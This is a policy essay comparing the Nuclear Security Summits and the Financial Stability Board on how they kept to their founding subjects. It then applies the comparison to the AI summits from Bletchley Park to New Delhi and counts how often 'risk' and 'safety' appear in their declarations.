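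Tobey (2016), a former senior official in the US nuclear security agency under President George W. Bush, explains in *Descending From the Summit* why voluntary pledges suited nuclear security. A government that guards its plutonium better is safer even if its neighbours do nothing, so it loses little by going first. In trade, arms control or emissions, a government that acts alone may lose business or weaken its defences. Egel (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, nevertheless saw the national climate plans of the Paris Agreement as the same approach in another field. If Tobey is right, it should work less well there, and most governments did miss the 2025 deadline for their climate plans.

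At Seoul in 2012, participants added the "gift basket", a joint pledge by a group of willing countries that didn't need the consent of the rest. They presented 13, on subjects such as smuggling, transport and reactor fuel that terrorists could not use in a bomb, and 42 of the 53 countries signed at least one. In 2014, 35 countries promised to write the IAEA's voluntary security guidelines into their national rules and to accept regular reviews. The US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, called this the "closest thing we have to international standards", according to the Arms Control Association's *States Commit to Nuclear Rules at Summit*. Jordan, China and India joined later, bringing the total to 38. Russia and Pakistan never signed, but they could not block the pledge.

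The communiqués, which did need consensus, were much weaker. In 2016 the Americans wanted all the leaders to accept a responsibility for nuclear security that they could not delegate. After negotiation, the text read "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility." Matthew Bunn of Harvard found no firm new commitments in that communiqué, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*.

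Governments also began to submit voluntary national progress reports in 2012. Each government wrote its own, but a leader who expected to report back in two years had a reason to act. Fitzpatrick and Pandza thought the method minimal because the reports showed whether a country had kept its promises, not whether its nuclear sites were secure.

### From one summit to four

Obama's staff first thought of the summit as a single event. Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, then offered to host a second, which made sense because Russia held so much of the nuclear material. But he had 2011 in mind, the White House preferred a two-year gap, and Russia had a presidential election in March 2012. Less than two weeks before the Washington summit, Obama asked President Lee Myung-bak of South Korea instead. According to Jun (2012), *Road to the 2012 Seoul Nuclear Security Summit*, Seoul accepted on 9 April,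 three days before the leaders met. The Netherlands agreed to hold the third summit at South Korea's request. Officials prepared it assuming it would be the last, until Obama announced in Berlin in June 2013 that the United States would host a fourth.

| Summit | Countries | New in the format | New on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | House gifts; a joint work plan | Security of uranium and plutonium |
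| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | Gift baskets; national progress reports | Radioactive sources; the link with reactor safety; sensitive information |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | An exercise for leaders | More attention to military material and plutonium stocks |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | 52 | Action plans for five international bodies; a contact group of officials | General counter-terrorism |

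The meeting in The Hague was so large that ten-minute speeches from every head of delegation would have taken about eight hours. The leaders instead did an exercise in which they had to decide how to respond to a made-up emergency involving a lost radioactive device. Tobey reports that some people had misgivings beforehand but that it went very well. The Americans used the idea again in 2016.

### What the summits achieved

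Counts of the national pledges differ. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) lists over 260 from the first three summits and nearly 90 from the fourth, or about 350 in all. The more familiar figure, 935, comes from a later study by two American arms control groups. Arms Control Association's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* (2018) calls these "actions" by 53 states, while Holgate calls them commitments. The higher count probably includes separate steps that the White House treated as parts of one pledge.

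The White House estimated that governments had carried out more than three-quarters of the pledges from the first three summits, and Holgate remembers the figure as about 80%. These rates may be generous, since governments chose what to promise and reported their own progress.

The treaty results are easier to check. The main treaty on protecting nuclear material originally covered only material in international transport. In 2005 governments agreed an amendment extending it to nuclear sites and to material used and stored at home. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the treaty's members to take effect. It had 20 ratifications in 2009 and about 100 by the time it took effect on 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit. The United States itself did not ratify until 2015, because Congress had to pass legislation first.

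Governments also removed or diluted uranium and plutonium at more than 50 sites in 30 countries, enough for over 150 nuclear weapons by the White House's estimate. Accounts differ on how many countries gave up all their weapons-usable material. The Arms Control Association counts eight participating states, the White House 14 countries and Taiwan, and Holgate 17 countries. *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (Malin and Roth, 2016) describes Argentina as the 18th country to do so since the summits began. The lowest figure leaves out countries that did not attend the summits, and the others may use different starting dates or different definitions of a country's last material.

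### What would have happened anyway

Some of these results owed little to the summits. The American programme that removed uranium from other countries dated from 2004 and built on earlier work. Loukianova calculates in *Improving Nuclear Security* that 16 countries and Taiwan had already given up all their material between 1992 and 2009. According to Tobey, 52 research reactors in 30 countries had switched from highly enriched uranium to safer fuel by the end of 2008. An American mission removed Chile's uranium in February 2010, and the US Department of Energy timed the announcement for the run-up to the first summit. Russia closed its last plutonium-producing reactor in the week of that summit, at the end of a long project.

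Governments also used the summits to finish old plans. The United States had been negotiating with Ukraine for more than ten years over its highly enriched uranium. Ukraine promised at the first summit to give it up and had done so by 2012. Some of it had been in Kharkiv, a city that became unstable two years later when Russia intervened in Ukraine. A 2000 agreement between the United States and Russia to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium each had stalled over details until officials completed it for the first summit. Diehl and Humphrey write in *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit* that some leaders came with plans that were "a decade in the making".

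Ratifications of the amendment also sped up, from about five a year between 2005 and 2009 to about eleven a year from then until 2016. Treaties often gain members faster once governments have had time to pass the laws, so the summits can't be credited with the whole increase. Reactor conversions slowed, from 18 in the five years before 2009 to nine between 2009 and 2014, but more reactors closed in the later period and the remaining ones were technically harder to convert.

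The results most likely to have needed a summit are promises that governments had previously refused to make. China and India had not been open to initiatives such as the security guidelines pledge before they signed it in 2016. Japan agreed in 2014 to give up more than 500 kilograms of uranium and plutonium from one research facility, the largest amount in the series, and completed the removal in two years. But mostly the summits got governments to make decisions sooner. This is valuable when material could be stolen, because it shortens the time the material is exposed.

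Participants did not meet the original goal. Many countries still had vulnerable material four years after Prague, and many still did in 2016, as Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* acknowledged. According to Malin and Roth, at least six countries had no armed guards at their nuclear sites after four summits, including the Netherlands, which had hosted the third.

### The pressures to widen

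Disarmament was the most persistent demand. Many governments without nuclear weapons consider existing arsenals a greater danger than terrorists, and they feared that nuclear security would distract from the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. In 2009 the British government suggested making nuclear security a "fourth pillar" of the NPT, beside disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, objected, and the phrase disappeared. According to CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, several states pushed for stronger disarmament language during the preparations for Seoul and held up the communiqué until the last days.

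By 2014 it was clear that the United States and Russia would not soon agree on further cuts to their arsenals. The dissatisfied governments, including Brazil and Egypt, issued a gift basket, a format the summits' organizers had invented. It declared that weapons in the hands of the nuclear powers were the largest threat and that disarmament would end the risk of nuclear terrorism. The group repeated the statement in 2016. Holgate, who disagreed with both claims, called it a "cri de coeur". Because nobody else had to sign the statement, the group could publish its demand without making it part of the summits' work. In a G7 negotiation, the same governments could have held out for a paragraph in the communiqué.

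Radioactive sources had more success as a topic. Hospitals and factories in every country use them, and a terrorist could scatter one with ordinary explosives. Such a "dirty bomb" would cause panic and contamination but not a nuclear explosion. In 2010 the leaders mentioned sources in their communiqué but otherwise set them aside, to keep the agenda manageable and perhaps, Fitzpatrick and Pandza suggest, to avoid attention to American shortcomings. South Korea, which had no weapons-usable material of its own, made the security of sources a main subject in Seoul. *The 2012 Nuclear Security Summit at Seoul* (Gill, 2020), a chapter by India's sherpa, says this suited Germany and France, which already cared about the issue. The subject stayed on the agenda. The 2010 communiqué opened with "nuclear terrorism", while the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016) opens with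 "The threat of nuclear and radiological terrorism".

Dirty bombs stayed on the agenda after both the South Korean and the Dutch summits, so adding them counts as widening it. The step was small, since the possible attackers and many of the precautions are the same as for nuclear weapons. It may also have been sensible, because a dirty bomb is far easier to make than a nuclear weapon, though far less deadly.

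Reactor safety entered the summit agenda after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, a year before the Seoul summit. Public attention moved to accidents, and Chinese participants at a workshop that October argued for adding safety and the spread of weapons to the agenda. The South Korean government, whose country depends on nuclear power, hoped the summit would help restore confidence in it. Participants settled on the overlap between safety and security, since saboteurs could cause the same kind of disaster as a tsunami. Nuclear safety and security became one of 11 priority areas in the Seoul communiqué. This let the organizers respond to Fukushima without taking on the whole subject of accidents, which had its own rules and experts. Loukianova does not mention the overlap among the main concerns of the Dutch hosts two years later.

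Military material was the one extension that the founding agenda plainly called for. About 83% of the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium belongs to military programmes, and it would be as useful to terrorists as civilian material. In the 2010 communiqué, the leaders recognized that governments must protect all nuclear material, including that in weapons. But governments with nuclear weapons regard secrecy as part of protecting their material, and nearly all the practical progress concerned civilian material. The Dutch hosts tried to get more attention for military stocks in 2014, without concrete results. For 2016, Switzerland led a public effort and the United States quietly tried to arrange a gift basket among the nuclear powers. Both efforts failed, according to Gill's *Coming Full Circle* (2020). The United States then published a statement on how it protects its own military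 material.

This failure weakens the claim that the participants covered 98% of the problem. They owned 98% of the material, but they mostly discussed the roughly one-sixth of it in civilian hands. The failure also shows that a short agenda can still depart from the founding one. The organizers kept the summits narrow partly by leaving out most of the material they had set out to secure, because its owners would not discuss it.

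The last pressure came from terrorism itself. The jihadist group Islamic State had seized territory in Iraq and Syria, and terrorists attacked Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016, days before the final summit. Gill writes that counter-terrorism in general moved to the front of the leaders' discussions in Washington. He regards this as a useful correction, because for two years specialists had steered the summits toward reducing stocks and disclosing more about them. If the series had continued, another host might have made terrorism the main subject of the next summit.

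Some disputes never reached the agenda. In 2010 the organizers made sure the texts did not name the proposed ban on producing bomb material, and Obama brought up sanctions against Iran only in private meetings. Sethi (2020), in *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process*, concludes that the summits succeeded because the Americans refused to let in disarmament and non-proliferation. The summits did add topics, including the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, but all of them were close to the original one.

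### The countries outside the room

Keeping countries out made the summits easier to run, but it alienated some of those left out. Iran announced its own conference for the same week in 2010, titled "Nuclear Energy for Everyone, Nuclear Arms for No One". Other excluded governments objected more quietly but for longer. Matchett (2018), in *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit*, quotes the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi as saying that at the IAEA in Vienna "we cannot mention the Nuclear Security Summit", because uninvited delegations would object. Participants opened several gift baskets for all IAEA members to sign, but only one of the three main ones gained any signatures from uninvited countries.

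The damage from excluding countries was clearest in the Non-Aligned Movement. Members that attended the summits, such as Egypt and Brazil, avoided criticizing them strongly, while excluded members led the criticism. The two groups otherwise had similar views on nuclear matters, which suggests that exclusion caused at least part of the hostility.

Matchett thinks the White House could have safely invited more countries. Holgate told her that only about ten more would have come if invitations had been open to all. The most useful results were house gifts and gift baskets, which didn't need unanimity, so a few more members could have done little harm. The 47 leaders in the room were also already too many for a real conversation, which weakened the case for keeping the group small. It is hard to say what the summits gained by turning away Bulgaria, which wanted to attend.

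Withholding invitations worked better as a bargaining tool. Belarus agreed to send its highly enriched uranium to Russia on the understanding that it would be invited to the Seoul summit. It had shipped 84 kilograms when the European Union and the United States imposed sanctions on it in August 2011 over human rights, and it kept the remaining 100 kilograms or so. Christopher Ford, a former official in the Bush administration, argued that such governments had learned from high-profile summits to demand something in return for their material. Fitzpatrick and Pandza reply that the sanctions are enough to explain the breakdown and that Belarus would not have shipped the 84 kilograms without the summit.

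The most serious absence, Russia's, was voluntary. In late 2014, after it annexed Crimea and the West imposed sanctions, Russia announced that it would not help prepare the 2016 summit, officially because it doubted the "added value" of another meeting. It also accused the organizers of interfering in the IAEA and suppressing dissent, and declared the political agenda exhausted. Its long cooperation with the United States on securing Russian sites ended that December. The two countries hold roughly 80% of the world's weapons-usable material, so the final summit could do nothing about one of the two largest stockpiles.

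A dispute over Ukraine broke up cooperation between the United States and Russia on nuclear security, though both countries still had an interest in it. The breadth of the agenda had little to do with Russia's departure. Tobey adds that the summits had become so identified with Obama that his poor relations with President Vladimir Putin probably kept Putin away. CSIS compares the summits with the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia chaired together and in which Russia remained involved.

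### The decision to stop

American officials had said from the start that the summits would not be permanent. Governments discussed the future of the series at every planning meeting before Seoul, and Fitzpatrick and Pandza found no interest among leaders in meeting every two years indefinitely. Each summit needed a new purpose to hold leaders' attention, and the organizers were running out of bold ideas. Officials in many capitals struggled to justify another trip by their head of government for a single technical subject. Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, compared the mood to tourism: "I have seen it. I have done it."

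By 2016 most of the easy work was also done. Argentina had given up its uranium, and the amended treaty had enough ratifications. South Africa had refused to give up its uranium, arguing that international inspectors already monitored it, and Russia and Pakistan had not joined the main pledge. Further summits might have had to report failures, which would have given leaders little reason to attend.

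Some specialists wanted leaders to keep meeting on nuclear security in another format. Fitzpatrick and Pandza considered adding the subject to the agendas of the G8 or the G20, and Malin and Roth proposed a meeting alongside the G20 summit once every four years. These proposals would have continued the nuclear security series by widening another one. Obama's government instead ended the summits in the last year of his presidency and left the subject to five existing international bodies and a contact group made up mostly of the former sherpas.

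So the series ended when its sponsor was about to leave office, rather than when the material was secure. Still, the organizers chose the end date in advance and announced it, which is rare. G7 leaders never decided whether their summits should continue, and each new host held another.

### Did the design keep the focus?

The design of the nuclear security summits partly explains why they stayed close to their founding subject. Six years after Rambouillet, the G7 leaders had issued statements on hijacking, refugees, Afghanistan and politics in general. Six years after its leaders first met, the G20 had taken on development, climate, energy and health. In the same length of time, the nuclear security summits had expanded from uranium and plutonium to radioactive sources, and had touched on reactor safety and computer security. They had not taken up trade or the world economy, though the financial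 crisis was still causing trouble when the leaders met in 2010.

The comparison looks less impressive if it counts meetings instead of years, because there were only four nuclear summits. By its own fourth summit, in Bonn in 1978, the G7 had issued only one statement outside economics, on hijacking, and it struck its best economic bargain at that meeting. Four meetings may be too few for any series to drift far. The G20 is a partial exception, since its leaders took up energy and climate at their third summit.

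There were also few changes of host. The United States held the first and last summits, and two close American allies hosted the others. Both allies still pressed for subjects of their own, about as eagerly as G20 presidencies, but what they added stayed within the nuclear field. CSIS suggests that the United States could have given them more freedom to shape their events. A fifth summit in Brazil or Egypt, which both sponsored the declaration on disarmament, would have better tested whether the format could keep a host from changing the subject.

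Three features, none of which requires a superpower, probably helped whichever country was in charge keep the summits on their subject. The name of the series described a specific task, so a host who wanted to discuss something else had to explain how it was connected. The sherpas were mostly nuclear or security specialists, who had no reason to bring in their colleagues' subjects. Gift baskets gave governments somewhere other than the communiqué to put a favourite cause.

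The rest depended heavily on the United States. American officials drew up the guest list, wrote the wish lists and kept disarmament in a side text. Obama was also exceptionally popular abroad in 2010, and foreign officials admitted privately that they could justify the summits at home only as a chance for their leaders to spend time with him. Holgate has since said that the organizers "papered over" the lack of a shared view of the threat, and that most governments attending didn't really believe in nuclear terrorism. They accepted the focus because they wanted to attend, which is a weaker basis for keeping it than agreeing with it.

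Belgium sent a different leader to each of the four summits, but their subject stayed the same. The sherpas and Washington kept it consistent, though Washington's support was weakening. A few weeks before the last summit, Obama asked Congress to cut spending on international nuclear security by 24% from the previous year. His officials explained that many projects were complete and work in Russia had ended, but in 2013 they had expected to spend almost twice as much.

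The narrow agenda also shortened the series. Tobey observes that the focus on one topic produced rapid action at first and summit fatigue later. To keep leaders coming, the organizers would have needed new subjects, which would have changed the summits' purpose. Ending the summits was the surest way to avoid that, and it was possible because one government could decide to do it.

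## Handing the founding subject to a permanent body

Ending the nuclear security summits kept the series from drifting, but many countries still had poorly guarded uranium and plutonium. Obama's government left securing them to existing organizations, and governments have since paid less and less attention to nuclear security. In 2009, by contrast, the G20's leaders created a permanent body, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), to work on their founding subject, financial stability, and went on holding summits. The FSB still works on much the same problem.

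### A club of regulators

The FSB grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up in February 1999 as a place for regulators to share information. The forum did not prevent the crisis of 2008. At the London summit in April 2009, the G20's leaders replaced it with the FSB and gave the new body a broader mandate. They endorsed its present charter in 2012, and it became an association under Swiss law the next year.

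The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) gives the FSB the job of finding weaknesses that could bring down the financial system and working out what regulators should do about them. The FSB also coordinates the international committees that write rules for banks, insurers and markets, and checks whether its members carry out what they agreed. The last of its ten listed tasks is any other task its members agree on within the charter.

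The Financial Stability Board has 70 member institutions, drawn from 25 jurisdictions and from international organizations such as the IMF. Britain has three seats, held by the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority. The charter requires each jurisdiction to send senior people, such as a central bank governor, the head of a regulator or a deputy finance minister. Those who agree to a recommendation can therefore often put it into effect themselves, whereas a G20 sherpa has to persuade other ministries to keep the promises in a communiqué. Hong Kong, Singapore and Switzerland have seats because they are financial centres, although none of them belongs to the G20.

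The FSB has a small staff, with about 38 people working in its Basel secretariat in March 2026, according to its annual financial report (FSB, 2026). The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, provides the offices free and pays nearly all of the other costs, which came to 15.2 million Swiss francs in the latest year. The FSB's members choose an unpaid chair from among themselves for three years, renewable once, so the chair does not change with the G20 presidency. The charter also calls for enough secretariat staff on open-ended contracts to retain "institutional memory". The G20 has trouble retaining it because each presidency sets up its own temporary office.

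The FSB's work follows a yearly cycle, and in February 2026 it published a programme with a month-by-month timetable (FSB, 2026). The FSB assesses weaknesses in the financial system twice a year and runs exercises with the IMF on possible future crises. Each November it lists the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. Members also review one another's regulation, and China and Türkiye were due for review in 2026. The chair reports to the G20's finance ministers and leaders by letter.

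### Staying on the subject while the G20 changed

The G20's agenda spread to 21 working groups by 2025, and the American presidency then cut it to four. The FSB hardly changed in size. It had 68 member institutions and 35 staff in 2020–21, according to an earlier FSB report. Its chair's letters to the G20 also continued under the American presidency. In August 2026 the chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets and of risks from the most advanced AI (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He wrote again in October, before the ministers met in Bangkok.

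In a survey by the South African G20 Presidency, 85% of members named setting up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) among the group's most effective initiatives. They were partly judging themselves, since nearly all of them have institutions in the FSB, and they were rating the 2009 decision to create it more than its recent work.

The FSB has also taken on new subjects, including crypto-assets, lending by investment funds and banks' use of AI. Most of these fit its task of finding threats to the financial system, which have changed since 2008. Its work on cross-border payments comes closer to widening that task, because slow or expensive transfers rarely endanger the system. The G20 wanted that work, which shows that summits can also give a permanent body extra subjects. Still, assessing weaknesses comes first in the 2026 programme, and most of the rest follows from it.

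### Strain in 2025 and 2026

Climate change caused the sharpest quarrel. In 2021 the FSB published a plan for dealing with financial risks from climate change, such as losses from floods. The FSB (2025) later described the plan as a response to what G20 members wanted "at that time". Bloomberg Tax's *US Draws Ire of France, Canada at Financial Stability Talks* (2025) reports that officials had to call a timeout at a meeting in June 2025. Michael Kaplan of the US Treasury had argued that climate should be a focus only if there was proof of an imminent risk to financial stability, and French, Dutch and Canadian officials objected.

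A month later the FSB promised better coordination and data sharing on climate risks but paused further policy work, according to Reuters' *G20's financial watchdog lays out climate plan but presses pause amid divisions* (2025). The 2026 work programme does not mention climate. Both sides could appeal to the founding mandate. Kaplan's test would have kept the FSB close to its original purpose, but a body that waits for proof of imminent danger will usually act too late, as regulators did in 2008. The FSB decides by consensus, so its members set the disputed subject aside, much as G7 leaders do.

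The G20 presidency also has more influence over the FSB than one might expect, given that the FSB has its own chair and staff. The FSB revises its work plans every year in response to the new presidency's requests. For 2026 it made "modernising" regulation a priority. Jones (2025) noted in *G20 financial watchdog backs modernising regulations* that an American government keen on easing rules was about to take over the G20 presidency. Many other members had already begun reviewing their own rules, so the choice was not simply Washington's. Still, the project could help governments loosen regulation, which the G20 created the FSB to tighten.

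The greatest weakness is in carrying out the reforms. During its presidency, South Africa asked for a review of progress, which Randal Quarles, a former chair of the FSB, led. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) found that members had largely finished reforming the trade in derivatives, the contracts that spread losses in 2008. But after nearly two decades, they had not fully implemented Basel III, the agreement on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Quarles warned of a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation". In the foreword to the FSB's 2025 annual report (2026), Bailey also described a slowdown, but called reports of the death of multilateralism "greatly exaggerated".

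The FSB can do little about a member that delays reforms. Members must undergo reviews by other members, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, but the charter creates no legal duties, and each jurisdiction decides when and how to act. A review can therefore embarrass a regulator without forcing a parliament to pass a law.

### Nuclear security after the summits

At the last nuclear security summit, in 2016, leaders approved action plans for the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol, and two groups of governments that cooperate against the spread of dangerous weapons and nuclear terrorism. Days later, Pomper (2016), in *After NSS glamour, sustainability questions linger*, complained that the plans largely restated older ones. Moretti, in *Some reflections on nuclear security diplomacy*, points out that they also gave none of the organizations a wider mandate. Holgate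 considers the plans a major legacy of the summits, but Roth (2024), in *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*, reports that many were still incomplete when ministers met in 2020.

Before that last summit, the American research group NTI had asked who would track progress and hold governments to their commitments once the meetings stopped. The contact group was part of the answer. Its members, mostly former sherpas, were to meet alongside the IAEA's annual conference. Pomper counted 29 founding countries and Moretti 40, a difference that may be due to late signatures, since countries that had not attended the summits could join. Moretti thought the group was promising because the sherpas had negotiated most of what the leaders approved. Roth writes that by 2020 the group was "floundering" and looking for a new leader. India had also promised a 2018 summit on terrorism with weapons of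 mass destruction but never held it.

The IAEA's conferences on nuclear security lasted better. It held the first with ministers in 2013, while the summits were still running, and others in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The number of ministers attending rose from 34 in 2013 to 47 in 2016 and 53 in 2020, but Roth reports that governments made fewer commitments than at the summits. The 2013 declaration contained no specific promises because every IAEA member present had to accept it.

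### Why the 2024 conference had no agreed text

More than 2,000 people from 142 countries came to Vienna in May 2024, according to the IAEA's *Securing Our Future*. For the first time, the ministers adopted no declaration. Diplomats told Roth that Iran had objected to language promoting gender diversity and that every other country was prepared to accept it. Davenport's *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* (2024) also attributes the failure to Iran. The official account, the IAEA's *ICONS 2024 Co-Presidents’ Report*, records only that governments did not reach consensus and names no country.

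The text therefore failed because of a dispute over a side subject, not over guarding uranium. Language on that subject had first appeared in an agreed statement in 2020, so Iran may have had other reasons to object four years later. But including it in the draft let a reluctant government reject the text without opposing nuclear security itself.

Australia and Kazakhstan, which presided over the conference together, issued a statement in their own names, and most of the countries present endorsed it. Davenport describes it as a reissue of the failed draft, while Roth believes the two countries wrote a bolder text than consensus would have allowed. The statement warned that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities could compromise their security, two years after Russia occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. It also supported another conference in 2028. Yet the IAEA's *Statement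 by the Co-Presidents of the International Conference on Nuclear Security 2024* (2024) repeats that responsibility for nuclear security "rests entirely" with each state, a principle that makes it hard for anyone else to check how well a state meets that responsibility.

Roth argues that it may be worth giving up full consensus to get a stronger statement. The gift baskets at the summits worked the same way, and some governments still use that method. The US Department of Energy announced in Vienna that 28 countries had signed a joint statement on keeping new nuclear power programmes secure. But Roth found that countries had signed up to only a handful of such initiatives in 2024, and that the pledges were weak.

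There has been little political progress since then. Writing ten years after the last summit, Holgate concludes that attention to nuclear terrorism has "undeniably waned" and that the gap between richer and poorer countries over the threat has widened again. In May 2026 a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, the third in a row. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the American and Iranian delegations had clashed over Iran's nuclear programme. That treaty is separate from the work on nuclear security, but many of the same governments will have to agree on a text in 2028.

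### Why one arrangement held up better

| | Financial Stability Board | Nuclear security after 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the subject | One body with its own charter | Five organizations and a contact group |
| Who attends the main meetings | Central bankers, regulators and finance officials from 25 jurisdictions | Ministers, diplomats and experts from more than 130 countries |
| Staff | About 38, working only for the FSB | Staff of the IAEA and other bodies, which have many other duties |
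| Checks on members | Reviews by other members, as an obligation of membership | Reviews only when a country invites them |
| Link to leaders | Regular reports to the G20 | No summit since 2016 |

The important difference between the FSB and the IAEA is how far their members let others look at their work. Financial regulators have a selfish reason to check on one another, since banks in a country with lax rules can take business from banks elsewhere, and a large failure in one country soon costs the others money. Governments with nuclear weapons own most of the nuclear material that needs guarding and prefer to keep its protection secret. Permanence cannot explain the two bodies' different results, because the IAEA is older than the FSB and much larger. Nor can a vague task, because guarding nuclear material is easier to define than keeping the financial system stable.

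The choice of members also mattered. Central bankers and bank supervisors share a profession, and many of them apply the rules they discuss. Holgate had hoped that diplomats at the IAEA would carry on their leaders' consensus, but they did not. Many developing countries regard nuclear security as a favour to the West, so it became part of older quarrels between blocs. Holgate now wants the people who design, build and run nuclear facilities to take on nuclear security, which would make the membership more like the FSB's.

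A small membership also makes agreement easier. Iran has no seat in the FSB, and Russia, which has one, has agreed to stay away from meetings for now. The IAEA has to hear every member. Moretti calls its universality "a double-edged sword" because it gives the agency legitimacy but slows its diplomacy. The FSB's narrower membership gives it less legitimacy. About 70 other jurisdictions can discuss its work in regional groups but have no vote in its decisions, even though those decisions may affect their banks.

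The comparison is flawed because the G20 still meets every year and can give the FSB new instructions, while the nuclear summits ended. People in rich countries also remember the 2008 financial crisis, whereas no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb. The FSB might have faded too if the G20 had stopped meeting in 2016.

### Does a permanent body cost a subject its leaders?

Pomper predicted in 2016 that nuclear security would sink from high politics to "a technical concern", and it largely has. Leaders were already tired of the subject before the handover, so the handover was not the main cause. Roth dates the peak of their interest to several years before the last summit. But losing their attention did matter. If the sherpas had done most of the work, as Moretti suggested, the contact group should have managed without summits. Its decline suggests that the sherpas' influence at home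 came from having a president or prime minister who would soon have to report progress to other leaders.

The evidence from finance is more mixed. Governments have slowed reforms their leaders once demanded, which fits the claim, although Quarles left the reasons for a second report. But the delays to Basel III happened while the G20's leaders were meeting every year, so regular summits evidently do not keep leaders interested in bank capital. The FSB's staff and reviews have at least kept a public record of what is unfinished.

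A permanent body may be most useful when leaders become interested again. The old Financial Stability Forum had worked for ten years without leaders' attention when the financial crisis came, and they were able to turn it into the FSB less than five months after their first summit. Leaders who returned to nuclear security now would find an IAEA office with higher standing and more money than before the summits, and the agency is revising its security guidelines again. But nobody has the job of checking how well each country guards its nuclear material.

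## The AI summits, judged by the same choices

The governments that began the AI summits in 2023 gave them no charter, staff or end date, much as the founders of the G7 had done. The AI summits' subject was closer to that of the nuclear security summits, a technical danger that a few countries could do most to control. The AI and nuclear security series have each had four meetings, but the AI summits have moved much further from their founding agenda.

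### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened the first AI summit to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments present, including those of the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or from systems that people fail to control. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The British government's statement to Parliament also listed a report on the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models.

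South Korea and Britain ran the second summit. President Yoon Suk-yeol and Sunak co-chaired an online session for leaders, and ministers met in person the next day, according to China Daily. The agenda now had three themes: safety, innovation and inclusivity. The leaders signed a short declaration and the ministers signed a longer statement, but China signed neither. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources printed both texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

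France widened the agenda much more. *The AI Summit Series*, an essay Velasco wrote before the Paris meeting, lists five workstreams: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust, and global governance. Safety was one part of the work on trust. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement and gave no immediate reason, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The British government later complained that the text was unclear about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security.

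India organized its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, from skills to energy efficiency. It was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), and about 118 countries took part (The Pioneer, 2026, *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*). Press reports give different endorsement totals because governments could endorse the declaration after the summit closed. Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 a few days later. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92.

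| Summit | Title | Chairs | Who signed the main text | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | First joint declaration on frontier risks; the science report |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and Britain | Leaders: ten countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Safety commitments by companies; plan for a network of safety institutes |
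| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France and India | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Platform for public interest AI; coalition on AI's environmental effects |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | India | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farm fund | Voluntary charters and shared resources on access, skills and science |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | Not yet held | Not yet held |

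### What the four texts contain

As some reports said, the New Delhi declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety". It also doesn't contain "safe" or "harm". The table compares it with the main texts of the earlier summits, using the leaders' declaration for Seoul and the copy of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The counts include forms such as "risks" and "risk-based" but exclude the lists of signatories.

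| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 800 | 890 |
| "Risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Main subjects | Frontier risks, testing, shared research | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Access, work, energy, open models | Access, skills, science, growth |

Word counts can mislead because a government can discuss a danger under another name. The New Delhi text has a section of about 100 words called "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the signatories recognize "the importance of security in AI systems". The Paris paragraph on trust and safety has about 70 words, and the only risks it mentions are those to "information integrity". Judged by what the texts discuss, the founding subject had already lost its place in Paris, a year before the vocabulary disappeared.

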